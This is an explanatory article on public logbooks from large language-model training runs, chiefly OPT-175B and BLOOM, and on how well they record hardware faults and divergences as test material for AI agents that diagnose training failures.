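# Public logbooks of large training runs as material for testing whether AI agents can diagnose failures

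## What is a training-run logbook, and why would an evaluator want one?

A training-run logbook is a dated record that engineers keep while they train a large AI model. They note what happened, what they suspected and what they did about it. The best-known public examples come from teams that trained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, between 2021 and 2023. Most companies keep such notes to themselves. The few on public view have a possible second use as test material. An evaluator, meaning someone who measures what AI systems can do, could hand an AI agent the record of a failure up to some moment and ask what went wrong. (An agent here is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and carries on for hours without a person.)

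### Thousands of machines in step

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the computers feed the model a batch of text, measure how badly it predicts each next word (the loss), and calculate the small change to each weight that would reduce the loss. These changes form the gradient, which a program called the optimizer uses to update the weights. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, describes a run of 154,391 steps for a model with only 2 billion weights. The run used 256 nodes, which are servers that each have several GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic.

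The GPUs work in lockstep. Each handles its share of the batch or of the model, and then they swap results in what engineers call a collective operation. Nobody's next step can begin until the swap is complete, so one slow GPU delays all the others and one dead node ends the job. Failure rates therefore add up. If a node fails on average once in a time $M_{\text{node}}$, a job on $N$ nodes fails about once in

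$$M_{\text{job}} \approx \frac{M_{\text{node}}}{N}.$$

If a node fails once a year, Foreman notes, a job running on 16,000 such nodes will have about 44 failures a day. Real failure rates per node are similar. Foreman gives 419 failures in 54 days for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which ran on about 16,000 GPUs, or nearly eight failures a day. At eight GPUs per node, that is 2,000 nodes, which would have five or six failures a day if each failed once a year, and some interruptions have causes other than a broken node.

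A run can survive crashes because it saves checkpoints, which are copies of everything it needs to resume: the weights, the optimizer's running statistics (about twice the size of the weights), the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. After a crash, the team restarts from the last checkpoint and loses the work done since then. For a 20-billion-weight model, Foreman measured a checkpoint of 232 GB, and each save stopped training for about 24 seconds.

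Foreman's rule for how often to save a checkpoint balances the time spent saving against the time spent repeating work after a crash. If a save takes $C$ seconds and happens every $T$ seconds, the run loses a fraction $C/T$ of its time to saving. A crash falls on average halfway between two saves, so the run loses a further $T/2M_{\text{job}}$ to repeated work, where $M_{\text{job}}$ is the mean time between failures. The total is smallest when the two losses are equal, at $T=\sqrt{2CM_{\text{job}}}$. With a 24-second save and a failure every three hours, the best interval is 12 minutes, and the run still wastes nearly 7% of its time. Writing the checkpoint in the background cuts the pause to 5.4 seconds. Argonne's first version of this took the job down because the background writes competed with the training traffic for the same network.

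Engineers watch a run mainly through curves. The loss should fall, quickly at first and then slowly. A sudden jump, which may or may not recover, is called a loss spike; a loss that keeps rising is a divergence. Engineers also plot the gradient norm, the overall size of the update signal at a step, because it can go wrong before the loss does. In trials of an 80-billion-weight model, Foreman saw the gradient norm go to infinity while the loss was still flat at about 12.9, but the loss followed only one step later. Runs with three different optimizers failed the same way, at steps 5, 9 and 14. Foreman concluded that the settings of any one optimizer were not to blame, and attributed the failure to the 16-bit number format at that model's width.

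That failure was at least visible on a curve. A silent fault raises no error, and the run may continue with wrong results. Foreman identifies the dangerous faults as those that produce no error message and leave the loss looking fine.

### One incident, from symptom to restart

Dealing with a failure has roughly five stages: detecting it, localising it, finding the cause, mitigating it and verifying the fix. Foreman records, with times to the second, how an incident on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer in May 2026 went through these stages, which is instructive for anyone hoping to score an agent on the result.

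The job printed step 37 at 21:06:41, with a loss of 11.80, and then printed nothing more, though no process had crashed. In this kind of hang, every process waits in the same collective operation for data that will not come, and the operating system reports them all as alive. A watchdog program detected the hang from the lack of output and killed the job after 30 minutes.

Localising the fault means finding the machine, link or piece of code where it occurred. This is hard in a synchronous job because the processes wait for one another, so the symptom appears on all the nodes at once. Here there was no error message that might have named the machine. The recovery script replaced the node hosting the first process with a spare, a swap that Foreman calls blind.

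To find a cause, Foreman first asks whether a retry reproduces the failure. A failure caused by a brief memory error or network flicker goes away, but one caused by a corrupt data file, a dead processor or a bad code change comes back. This only halves the list of possible causes, but it takes only one restart. A root cause in the strict sense is the fault whose removal would have prevented the symptom, and Foreman's timeline of the May hang contains none.

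A mitigation is any action that gets training going again, whether or not anybody knows why it stopped. Here the mitigation was a second attempt, launched at 21:36:45, four seconds after the watchdog fired. Other mitigations include rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, which discards the steps since, and lowering the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps).

The second attempt reached step 296 before the job's allotted time ran out, but that doesn't show that replacing the node fixed the hang. The node may have been faulty, or the network may have failed briefly, in which case any restart would have worked. To find out, the team would have had to put the old node back and wait for another hang, and few teams with a model to finish would use machine time on that.

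Some diagnoses have stronger evidence. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, a chapter of Stas Bekman's online handbook ML Engineering, describes one from experiments before the main training run of BLOOM, a language model he worked on as an engineer. A 104-billion-weight model could not get past its first few thousand steps, and the team found that the default spread of the random starting weights, 0.02, was far too large for a model of that size. The failure kept returning until they changed that one setting, which is about as good as evidence for a diagnosis from a live run gets.

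A logbook can document these stages very unevenly. Detection and mitigation are the most likely to be recorded, because they happen at specific times and the next person on shift has to know about them. A list of removed machines gives some idea of how the engineers localised a fault, but the reasoning between detection and mitigation is lost unless someone wrote it down. For verification, the only evidence is often that no later entry reports the same problem.

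Bekman recommends reading logbooks because they let you see exactly what happened and how the team got past it. Those are the two well-documented stages, and they leave out the cause. He is much more guarded about causes. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, the gallery of loss curves in his ML Engineering, warns that its explanations are "more often than not educated guesses". Theory has not settled the matter since. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, a 2026 ICML paper, disputes the earlier view that spikes arise when training enters a sharply curved region of the loss. It instead attributes them to a flaw in how Adam, the standard optimizer, adjusts its step sizes. Even a careful, honest engineer could therefore have recorded the wrong cause for a spike in 2022.

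### What teams have published

Bekman also keeps a list of public logbooks. As it stood in February 2024, ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) had six entries:

| Year | Model | Who trained it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Experiments before BLOOM | BigScience, an open research collaboration |
| 2022 | BLOOM-176B | BigScience |
| 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta |
| 2022 | GLM-130B | THUDM, a group at Tsinghua University |
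| 2023 | IDEFICS-80B | Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models |
| 2023 | BloombergGPT 50B | Bloomberg |

Even six overstates the number of separate logbooks, because the Bloomberg entry points to one section of the model's paper and two of the others belong to a single project. Bekman asked readers to send in any he had missed, so the short list is some evidence that there was little else to find, at least up to that date. Anyone who wants hundreds of independent incidents from logbooks in the strict sense has only a handful of teams to start from, all using hardware from the same few years.

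Other kinds of record add to the available material, but each contains different information. A logbook, of which OPT-175B's is the best known, records the sequence of events and the engineers' suspicions in their own words, including the wrong ones. It is the only kind of record that shows engineers working on a problem before they know the answer.

A table of interruptions, such as the one Meta published for Llama 3, counts the events that stopped a run and sorts them by cause. An evaluator can use it to learn how common each kind of failure is, which a logbook from a single smaller run cannot establish. But the table doesn't describe a failure's symptoms or how it unfolded, and gives only the category someone at the company assigned afterwards.

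Infrastructure papers describe how a team built its cluster, tested it and kept it healthy. In *From bare metal to a 70B model*, for example, the AI company Imbue describes setting up its own cluster to train a 70-billion-weight model, and warns that one unreliable link among more than 12,000 could slow the entire run. Such papers are useful for learning which faults to expect and which checks expose them. They tend to present individual incidents as illustrations, with the outcome already known.

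Since 2025 some teams have also publicly released a run's telemetry, the measurements the machines recorded during the run, with a written post-mortem of what went wrong. This combination is the most promising for a test, because an agent could look at the curves before seeing anyone's interpretation of them. However, people writing a post-mortem already know the outcome and can easily leave out the false leads that fill a logbook.

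### Ten GPU-hours against a million

Evaluators already have tests in which agents train models, but these are far smaller than the runs in the logbooks. A prominent one, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. It gives an agent a small model of 1.7 to 4 billion weights, a target test such as school mathematics or Python programming, and ten hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Four models and seven target tests make 28 combinations, each costing up to about $30 in GPU time.

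The setup has stayed the same while the agents have improved. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a later paper on an agent system built for this benchmark, follows the official protocol of one 80 GB GPU and ten hours, with the same 28 combinations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the same fixed window on its *PostTrainBench* page. Researchers sometimes use a larger compute budget for their own experiments. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), Lim, Huang and colleagues used four GPUs for the ten hours, or 40 GPU-hours.

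By Foreman's figures, BLOOM trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. That is nearly a million GPU-hours, enough for about 100,000 PostTrainBench trials. The gap is also large for smaller models. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) puts a full run at hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and its own model, 801-30B, has 30 billion weights.

Size matters here mostly because it affects diagnosis. Rank and colleagues print a condensed trace of Claude Opus 4.5 training a 4-billion-weight model to write Python. Its first training attempt ran out of time after five hours and 43 minutes, 38% of the way through about 200,000 examples. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. Later an evaluation crashed with an error that named a missing file, and the agent downloaded the file. Lim and colleagues, who analysed 1,338 such trials, found that agents reliably diagnose and repair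 failures of this sort. But both failures in the trace came with a message and happened on one machine, and the agent could test its guess by running the job again. In the 900 trials where training started, agents launched 5,111 training runs, nearly six per trial.

The people in charge of a full training run get one attempt. *No Second Run* reports that an experiment isolating a single cause takes GPU-weeks, so most hypotheses never get a proper test. They have to choose between explanations using the evidence they already have, which may be spread across data, infrastructure and training teams, none of which sees all of it. This is a different skill from trying several things and keeping the best, and a high PostTrainBench score is weak evidence of it. Whether agents have this skill already matters in practice, since the 801-30B team reports that agents traced several faults during its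 training.

An evaluator could try to stage such failures on purpose, but a single GPU can't reproduce a fault hidden among 12,000 links, and staging one at full scale is very expensive. Of the three 80-billion-weight trials that Foreman describes, the one that lasted longest used about 6,100 node-hours to reach step 14. With a logbook, somebody has already paid for the failure, and the evaluator pays only for a model to read some pages of notes.

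## What does the OPT-175B logbook record about diagnosis?

The OPT-175B logbook is a 114-page record that Meta engineers kept while training a language model of 175 billion weights at the end of 2021. They wanted to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model that outsiders could use only as a paid service, and to let researchers study a model of that size directly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) describes the resulting model, covers what went wrong during training in less than a page, and refers readers to the logbook for details. Meta AI's launch announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, promised all the team's development notes along with the logbook.

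Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has also given talks about the run. *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022) contains unofficial minutes of one at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Fu announced another at Stanford in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023), and Zhang's slides for that talk covered the attempts by number.

These records are very good on what happened and what the engineers did next, but much weaker on why it happened. The engineers mostly didn't need to know why hardware faults occurred, but they badly wanted to know why training diverged and never really found out.

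### Who kept it, and on what machines

Teague describes a team of five engineers with three months of machine time. A post on the fast.ai course forum, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, gives the number as nine. Zhang told the Stanford audience that the core team was five and that many others helped, so both figures may be right. Apart from the cloud provider's support desk, the team had no operations staff, so the same people chose the learning rate and replaced broken servers.

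The paper gives the size of the job as 992 A100 GPUs, and the project's final update gives 1,024. The 32 extra GPUs, or four eight-GPU servers, were probably spares, since Zhang said at NeurIPS that the team needed to hold a few GPUs back to replace any that failed.

The job ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The reference page *OPT-175B* infers this because the main logbook refers to "CSP" and "cloud", while the logbook for the smaller OPT models has the same tool names with "azure" in them. Somebody evidently replaced the provider's name before publication. The change is harmless, but it means that the public text has been edited at least once.

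The smaller OPT models may also give an evaluator useful material. Analytics India Magazine lists eight sizes, from 125 million to 66 billion weights. According to Teague, the 66-billion-weight model needed several restarts and was even less stable than OPT-175B.

Entries can be very short. The university course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote several, such as "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" and "We need to swap out 68." The team gave each configuration a whole number and each relaunch a decimal, so 12.52a is a launch within the twelfth configuration. The engineers also had the loss and other curves on screen for much of the day. The course notes point out that curves don't show why somebody changed a setting or stopped a run early, so a reader needs the written entries to learn this.

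### About two restarts a day

Zhang and colleagues report at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware over two months, and the removal of more than 100 hosts (servers) from the job. They also estimate more than 70 automatic restarts, in which software relaunched the job by itself. They got this estimate by subtracting the number of manual restarts from the number of hosts removed, which assumes that each restart removed one host. But one entry in the course notes reads "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI", which in the usual cluster shorthand means two machines, nodes 1 and 39. If many manual restarts removed several hosts, there were fewer automatic restarts than estimated. Restarts that removed no host would have the opposite effect.

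Taken at face value, the figures give about 105 hardware restarts, or nearly two a day. The job used 124 hosts at a time, so each host failed on average once every nine or ten weeks. That is more than five times the once-a-year rate in Foreman's example.

The *OPT-175B* page uses the project's own numbers to estimate how much of the time the run was making progress. Training took $4.30\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and each GPU managed 147 trillion a second. On 1,024 GPUs that comes to

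$$\frac{4.30\times10^{23}}{147\times10^{12}\times 1{,}024}\approx 2.86\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 33\ \text{days}.$$

The calendar time is less certain. The project's records run from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, but Zhang has given the length of training as 56. Dividing 33 days by each gives an uptime of about 52% or 59%. The page prints 51.7% and 58.9% but doesn't explain the missing week. Zhang's slides date the start of run 12, which produced the model, to the middle of November. Counting 56 days back from 6 January gives 11 November, so the 56 days probably cover run 12 alone and the 63 days include run 11, which the team abandoned. If so, 59% is the better figure for run 12.

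"Uptime" is a slightly misleading name for this estimate, which is closer to the share of calendar time that went into the finished model. The paper's 147 trillion is the best speed the team reached, so the GPUs were probably busy for more than 33 days. Time spent on steps that a rollback later discarded also presumably counts as lost, although the machines were working.

Of the run's 56 days, 23 were lost, but neither the paper nor the estimate shows how many went to failed servers and how many to repeating steps after a divergence. According to a logbook entry, idle machines cost $2,500 an hour, so 23 idle days would have cost about $1.4 million. That helps to explain why the engineers preferred a quick restart to a careful investigation.

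### Attempts 12.01 to 12.15: hardware

According to Zhang's slides, run 12 had problems from the start. Attempt 12.01 lost a GPU, and the next three stopped with errors from CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. Attempts 12.05 and 12.06 hung. Attempt 12.08 failed with an error from NCCL, the library GPUs use to exchange results, and 12.09 failed with another CUDA error. Attempt 12.10 lost another GPU, and 12.11 ran but slowed down.

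These labels come from different stages of a diagnosis. "Lost GPU" identifies the failed part. "CUDA error" identifies the software layer that reported a failure, which many different faults can cause. "Job hanging" describes only a symptom. None of them is strictly a root cause, but a lost GPU is close enough in practice because the engineer can replace the server.

Foreman first checks whether a retry reproduces a failure, and here it did, since runs 12.05 and 12.06 both hung. This suggests a problem that a restart doesn't clear, such as a faulty machine still in the job. The slides do not list 12.07 as a hang, but they also don't say what changed before it launched, which an evaluator would need to know to learn anything from the sequence. If someone removed a host, that host becomes the leading suspect. If nobody changed anything, a passing network fault is more likely.

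Zhang and colleagues describe a fixed procedure for manual restarts. They paused the run, ran diagnostic tests on the nodes, took any that failed out of service, and resumed from the last checkpoint. This only locates the faulty machine, which was all they needed, and a failed test is a fairly reliable sign that a node should be removed. The procedure did not always resolve hangs. In her summary of attempts 12.17 to 12.34, Zhang still lists "mysterious job hanging issues" alongside memory errors, lost GPUs and storage problems.

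Someone at Stanford asked her how she could tell whether a failure came from a bug, a bad setting or broken hardware. She answered that there was no good method, only trial and error, and that some hardware faults had been impossible to reproduce. Part of the difficulty was that, according to Teague's minutes, the team could not see into some layers of the hardware and software it was using.

### What the loss scale measures

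The team's best warning of a divergence was the loss scale, a number needed because OPT-175B stored its weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and time. The positive numbers FP16 can hold range from about $6\times10^{-8}$ to 65,504. Gradients are often below this range and are rounded to zero, so the corresponding weights stop learning.

The standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number $S$, the loss scale, before calculating the gradients. Every gradient $g$ then comes out $S$ times larger, and the program divides by $S$ again before it updates the weights. A gradient of $10^{-8}$ would vanish by itself, but with $S=65{,}536$ the computer stores it as about $0.00066$. The scale has to keep each stored value within the range of the format:

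$$6\times10^{-8}\lesssim |S\,g|\le 65{,}504.$$

OPT used a dynamic version, in which the program adjusts $S$ during training. When a gradient overflows, the program discards that step and lowers $S$. After a while without overflow, it raises $S$ again. $S$ therefore tends to stay a little below 65,504 divided by the largest gradient in the model, which gave the team a rough estimate of that gradient without measuring it separately.

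A loss scale below 1 means that some gradient is too large for FP16 even without being scaled up. If the scale keeps falling towards zero, the program is discarding step after step. The team had set a minimum scale, and an engineer wrote in a note a week after Thanksgiving that training repeatedly hit it and stopped. Restarting from earlier checkpoints sometimes got the run "a bit further (~100 or more steps)" before the same thing happened.

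### The divergences

The trouble with the loss started before run 12. Run 11 began in early November with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and became unstable within a few hundred steps. Zhang's slides give the sequence of changes that followed:

| Attempt | Change |
|---|---|
| 11.1 | Learning rate cut to $7.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 11.2 | Gradient clipping threshold lowered from 2.5 to 1.5 |
| 11.3 | Relaunch after an uncorrectable memory error |
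| 11.4 | Validation less often, to save time |
| 11.5 | Gradient norm still spiking; clipping lowered to 1.0 |
| 11.6 | Batches with a gradient norm above 1.0 skipped, with poor results |
| 11.7 | New portion of data, more weight decay, a different optimizer setting |
| 11.8 | Weight decay back to its old value, clipping off |
| 11.9 | Settings of 11.7 again, clipping on, learning rate $6\times10^{-5}$ |
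| 11.10 | Calculation rearranged to avoid overflow; one activation function exchanged for another |

(Gradient clipping shrinks the whole update whenever its norm exceeds a threshold $c$, by the factor $c/\lVert g\rVert$. Weight decay pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step.)

In run 11, the engineers at first mostly changed one thing at a time between attempts. By attempt 11.7 they were changing three things at once, and after that they could not have traced an improvement to any one change. The hardware also failed at 11.3, so anyone reconstructing the incident has to separate two unrelated problems. Attempt 11.10 kept going, but the team could not tell whether the model was learning anything. They abandoned run 11 and started run 12 with settings as close as possible to those published for GPT-3 and for Megatron, Nvidia's training code.

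Run 12 became unstable too. Zhang and colleagues describe three signals that tended to occur together: the loss diverged, the loss scale crashed to zero, and the overall size of the last layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) spiked. They rightly call this a correlation, because large activations can produce large gradients, which push the loss scale down, but an unstable optimizer could cause all three. In Teague's minutes, the loss scale often went wrong first, so it is a useful alarm, but it doesn't identify the fault.

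The team also used these signals to choose where to restart. The checkpoint had to come from a time when the loss scale was still at least 1.0, and the activation norms had to fall after the restart instead of growing without limit. An engineer can check the first condition in the record but has to restart the job to check the second. After restarting, the team lowered the learning rate. Starting at attempt 12.42, it went from $9.0\times10^{-5}$ to $6.0$, then $5.4$, then $4.0$, back up to $6.0$, and down again to $4.5$ and $3.0$ (all $\times10^{-5}$). The model got through 143,000 steps this way.

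Lowering the learning rate worked, but that is weak evidence about the cause. A lower learning rate makes every update smaller and will calm almost any instability, whether it comes from the data, the number format or the optimizer. Some of the interventions also came before a failure, so nobody knows whether the run would have diverged without those restarts. Zhang said she spent much of her time watching the loss so that she could step in before a failure, and the course notes describe the team lowering the learning rate when the loss only looked risky.

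### What the paper leaves out

The paper gives the totals, the three signals, the restart rule and a plot of the learning rate. It omits the order of events and most of the failed attempts, and in two places these omitted details change the meaning of its summary.

Zhang and colleagues report that lowering the gradient clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3 early in training "helped with stability". In the slides, the team makes this change at attempt 12.16, and the next heading, for attempts 12.17 to 12.34, is "All the instabilities". Hardware caused some of those restarts, and the run might have been worse without the change. But a reader of the paper alone would think the lower threshold fixed the instability, while in the slides it looks like one more thing the team tried.

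The paper reports that the team switched its optimizer from AdamW, a version of Adam, to plain SGD, a simpler method, and switched back because learning "plateaued quickly". According to the slides, the engineers first tried to imitate SGD by changing Adam's settings in attempts 12.35 to 12.40, then discovered that one setting had never taken effect, which made all six attempts void. Attempt 12.41 used real SGD, but a bug switched off weight decay and the learning rate was probably too low. A low learning rate would itself make learning plateau. The paper's explanation therefore rests on a single flawed attempt, and an agent that recommended SGD with a higher learning rate would contradict the paper without being clearly wrong.

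### Faults found before the final run

The faults with the best-established causes in the OPT record raised no error. One was a bug in the code that splits the model's calculations across GPUs. The team found it during the October trials, after several runs meant to compare settings. The bug had invalidated those comparisons, and the team then repeated an earlier configuration with the corrected code.

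The other was in the data, where a processing step had inserted extra escape characters, such as the backslashes that programmers put in front of quotation marks. The model learned to predict them, so the symptom was a loss that looked too good while the model learned very little. According to the course notes, small-scale trial runs exposed serious problems in the dataset before the full run began.

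The team could establish such causes because it could repeat runs. It also relied on comparing runs to choose its data. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of the Pile, a public text collection, because they tended to cause gradient spikes in a model with 1.3 billion weights, where comparisons take little compute. But many of the problems at 175 billion weights were hard to reproduce in smaller models, according to Teague, so small-scale comparisons were of limited use for diagnosing the divergences.

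### Which parts of a diagnosis got written down

To turn one of these incidents into a task, an evaluator needs to know which parts of the reasoning were written down. The entries and the slides' summaries of them are unevenly distributed when sorted by kind.

| Kind | Example | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | "Node failure at ~1950 steps" | Very |
| Hypothesis | The old activation function contains a cubic term that might cause instability (11.10) | Rare for hardware, occasional for the loss |
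| Test | Real SGD in place of AdamW (12.41) | Rare, and seldom clean |
| Action | "Replaced node-[1,39] in cloud UI" | Very |
| Outcome | About 100 more steps, then the same overflow | Often only implied by the next attempt |

Even the common kinds of entry tend to be bare. For example, "We need to swap out 68" gives an instruction but no reason.

Hypotheses are scarcer, partly because of how the team worked. Teague's minutes describe a team that had no formal process for experiments and made decisions mostly through debate among the engineers, so some of the reasoning an evaluator would most like to see was probably spoken. Some of it can be inferred from the actions. Lowering a clipping threshold implies that the engineers suspected the size of the gradients, but they could have replaced a node for any reason from a failed memory test to a hunch.

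One of the more plausible explanations for the divergences came up eleven months after the run ended, when Zhang said at NeurIPS that not using bfloat16, another 16-bit format, had been an oversight. Bfloat16 is less precise than FP16 but has about the same range as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so gradients almost never overflow and the loss scale becomes unnecessary. An audience member added that FP16 was known for numerical instability. If they were right, part of the trouble came from a choice the team had made before the first entry of run 12, and lowering the learning rate was a workaround. The team never retrained the model in bfloat16 to find out, so the recorded cause of these incidents remains open to doubt.

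## What do the BLOOM training notes record about diagnosis?

BigScience trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer between March and July 2022. Its engineers had already run into the same trouble as Meta's. A trial model with 104 billion weights kept diverging in FP16 for several months, and they never got it to train properly. They then switched to bfloat16, the format Zhang later said her team should have used, and the main run had almost no problems. BigScience changed several other things at the same time, so this can't show that bfloat16 alone fixed the problem, which the OPT team never tested. The notes are more useful on the failures themselves, because the team published the curves as well as written notes.

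### Diaries, specifications and a live log

More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered for BigScience, according to its paper *BLOOM* (2024), so its engineers were writing for readers who had not been present for the work. That may be why they explained more than Meta's engineers did.

The front page of BigScience's code repository, *Research workshop on large language models*, links to a similar set of documents for each large run, including the launch script, the log, a diary that the team called its chronicles, and a specification that gives reasons for the settings. BLOOM has two diaries, one for the preparations and one for the run itself. A shorter file, *Lessons learned*, summarizes what the team learned from its trial models of 13 billion and 104 billion weights.

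The training program wrote the log. Each line gives the step number, the loss, the gradient norm, the learning rate, the seconds the step took and the number of steps skipped. At step 85,376, for example, the loss was 1.98, the gradient norm 0.132 and the time 104.7 seconds. Every hour, an automatic job copied the log to a public site, along with the files that a program called TensorBoard uses to draw the curves, so most of the log was public before anybody knew how the run would end.

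The specification for the main run, BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, lists 416 A100 GPUs in 52 servers, of which the job used 384 and the team held 32 in reserve. A script checked every hour that the job was either running or queued. The engineers noted that this check was out of date, because once they had the machines to themselves, a queued job was itself a fault, and the script would have treated it as healthy.

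### Months of divergence at 104 billion weights

BigScience expected instability above 100 billion weights and designed the trial model to provoke it. The specification, *Train 8*, describes a stop-and-go experiment that nobody intended to complete. The engineers made the model unusually wide for its depth, with 16,384 numbers passing between its 32 layers, a ratio of 512 when the usual range was 150 to 200. They also switched to logging every step so that they could trace a sudden jump in the loss to the text the model had just read.

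The file names in BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* include the time of each launch, which dates some of the attempts. Experiment 5 began on 30 September 2021. Experiment 11, which halved the learning rate, began on 18 October, and *tr8-104B-logs* holds at least six launches of it over the next five days. One of those files is only 4 kilobytes, while others run to megabytes, and the next launch came 39 minutes later, so the job probably died almost at once. A further series, labelled "bnb", starts on 3 November in BigScience's *tr8b-104B-logs*. The label probably stands for bitsandbytes, the software library from which the team took the idea of normalising the embedding (the table that turns each piece of text into numbers).

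*Lessons learned* sorts the changes by whether they helped, without dating them. The last column here comes from the specification of the main run.

| Change to the 104B model | Recorded effect | Setting in the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the random starting weights cut from 0.02 to 0.006 | "Huge difference" to stability | 0.0048 |
| Extra normalisation after the embedding | Helped a lot with spikes that never recovered | Kept |
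| Learning rate halved to $3\times10^{-5}$ | Fruitful, but a huge spike at step 11,500 took about 2,000 steps to recover | $6\times10^{-5}$ |
| Adam's $\beta_2$, which sets how long it remembers past gradients, cut from 0.999 to 0.95 | Did not work | 0.95 |
| Different ratio of width to depth | Did not work | About 205 |
| Longer warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises | Did not work | Slightly shorter than the 104B model's first setting |

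The "worked" list would be an unreliable answer key for an evaluator. The team dropped one change from that list, the lower learning rate, and kept one from the other list, the lower $\beta_2$. The engineers write in *Train 8* that the model trained faster with the lower $\beta_2$, which explains why they kept it even though it did not fix the divergence.

The starting weights deserve a closer look, because the formula shows why a default that suited small models failed here. Each number a layer passes on is a sum over all $h$ of its inputs, each multiplied by a random weight. If the weights have a spread of $\sigma$, the variance of the sum grows in proportion to $h\sigma^2$. The team took its rule from an earlier paper:

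$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2}{5h}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad h\sigma^2=0.4.$$

The default of 0.02 satisfies this at a width of 1,000. At a width of 11,600, which the team used for its worked example, $h\sigma^2$ comes to 4.6, more than eleven times too much. (That width also shows that the team had given up the very wide shape, since 104 billion weights at 11,600 means 64 layers and a ratio of 181.)

The new value got the model past its first few thousand steps, but the model eventually diverged again, and the team's later accounts still describe the 104B model as a failure. One or more other faults must have caused the later divergence.

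Some failed attempts carry information about the cause too. One was a change to the attention calculation, where the program multiplies two large tables, $Q$ and $K$, and then divides by a constant $n$. In FP16 the product can overflow before the division happens. Corby Rosset, who was advising the team, proposed dividing first:

$$\frac{QK^{\top}}{n}=\frac{Q}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{K^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

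The two sides are mathematically equal, but the right-hand side keeps the intermediate numbers small. In *ML Engineering*, Bekman presents this as an example of making a calculation more stable but doesn't say whether it worked. *Lessons learned* lists it among the things that did not work. Overflow at that point was therefore not the whole problem, though it could still have happened elsewhere.

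The team also changed the random seed, which sets the order of the training text, among other things. If a single bad passage had caused a spike, a new order should have removed the spike or moved it to wherever the passage now fell. The engineers found that the problem usually "would just shift elsewhere". This fits a model that was already so unstable that a small disturbance could cause a spike, or a dataset with bad text throughout. It doesn't fit a single bad document very well.

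### Three kinds of spike

Bekman, in ML Engineering, divides loss spikes into those that recover fast, those that recover slowly and those that never fully recover. The 13-billion-weight trial had many of the fast kind, some of them huge, and training continued normally after them. IDEFICS-80B, a later Hugging Face model that takes images and text as input, had a spike that recovered slowly. In one of the 104B attempts, the loss spiked, began to recover, then rose again and never recovered. Other 104B attempts diverged without a spike, and in some of these the model made a little progress after each restart before diverging again.

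These descriptions depend on what happened after a spike, so an engineer can't apply them when the spike appears and the decision to wait or roll back has to be made. The 104B spike at step 11,500 shows how long it can take to learn the outcome. In *Lessons learned*, the team lists patience among its remedies but adds that more often than not the model did not recover.

Bekman usually attributes a spike to a pocket of bad data, but he adds that the batch just before the spike often contains nothing odd and the trouble may have started many steps earlier. Checking the data is also a lot of work, because a full-size batch in the 104B run held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens (word pieces), or about three million words. BigScience released the text around some of the spikes in *misc-test-data*. The largest of the three files, from the 13B run, is 96 MB.

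IDEFICS provides a clue that takes less work to get, because it trained on two datasets and its engineers plotted a separate loss for each. Sometimes both losses spiked together and sometimes only one did. A spike in one alone points towards that dataset, and a spike in both points towards something they share, such as the optimizer, but neither is proof. Google's team for PaLM, another large language model, saw dozens of loss spikes at irregular intervals and never found the root cause. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches they suspected.

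### FP16, dirty data or something else

Hugging Face, whose staff ran much of the engineering, blames the number format. Its article *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls FP16 "a no-no" for huge models and claims the team proved this to itself with the 104B runs. Bekman is more careful in *ML Engineering*. He thinks the two main obstacles were FP16 and data with a lot of garbage in it, and he credits the main run's success to bfloat16, much cleaner data and the normalised embedding. Elsewhere in the handbook he also calls the smaller starting weights one of the crucial reasons. *Lessons learned*, which covers only the trial models, doesn't mention the number format or data cleaning.

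BigScience changed the number format, the data, the normalisation, the starting weights, the model's shape and the way it tracks word order between the failed model and the successful one. It also moved from GPUs with 32 GB of memory to A100s with 80 GB. Because so much changed, the second model's success can't show which change mattered. Neither Hugging Face nor Bekman reports a rerun of the 104B model with only the format changed, the test that would have come closest to settling this.

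Evidence from outside the project gives some support to FP16 as a cause. Hugging Face adds that the engineers behind a 530-billion-weight model gave BigScience the same advice, and Meta's experience also supports it. But Meta did finish training a model larger than the 104B one in FP16, with a great many restarts. The format probably made large models much harder to train without making it impossible, and it's hard to say how much of the 104B failure was due to the data. An agent could reasonably answer "number format and dirty data". An answer that gave only one of these, or added the starting weights, would be about as well supported.

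### How many spikes BLOOM had

The main run had one loss spike, which recovered within 200 steps, according to Bekman's ML Engineering. Hugging Face likewise describes the training as "surprisingly smooth". Some later summaries differ, such as the slides of a June 2026 talk at sam.onl (2026), which list "frequent loss spikes" for BLOOM-176B next to a mention of embedding normalisation.

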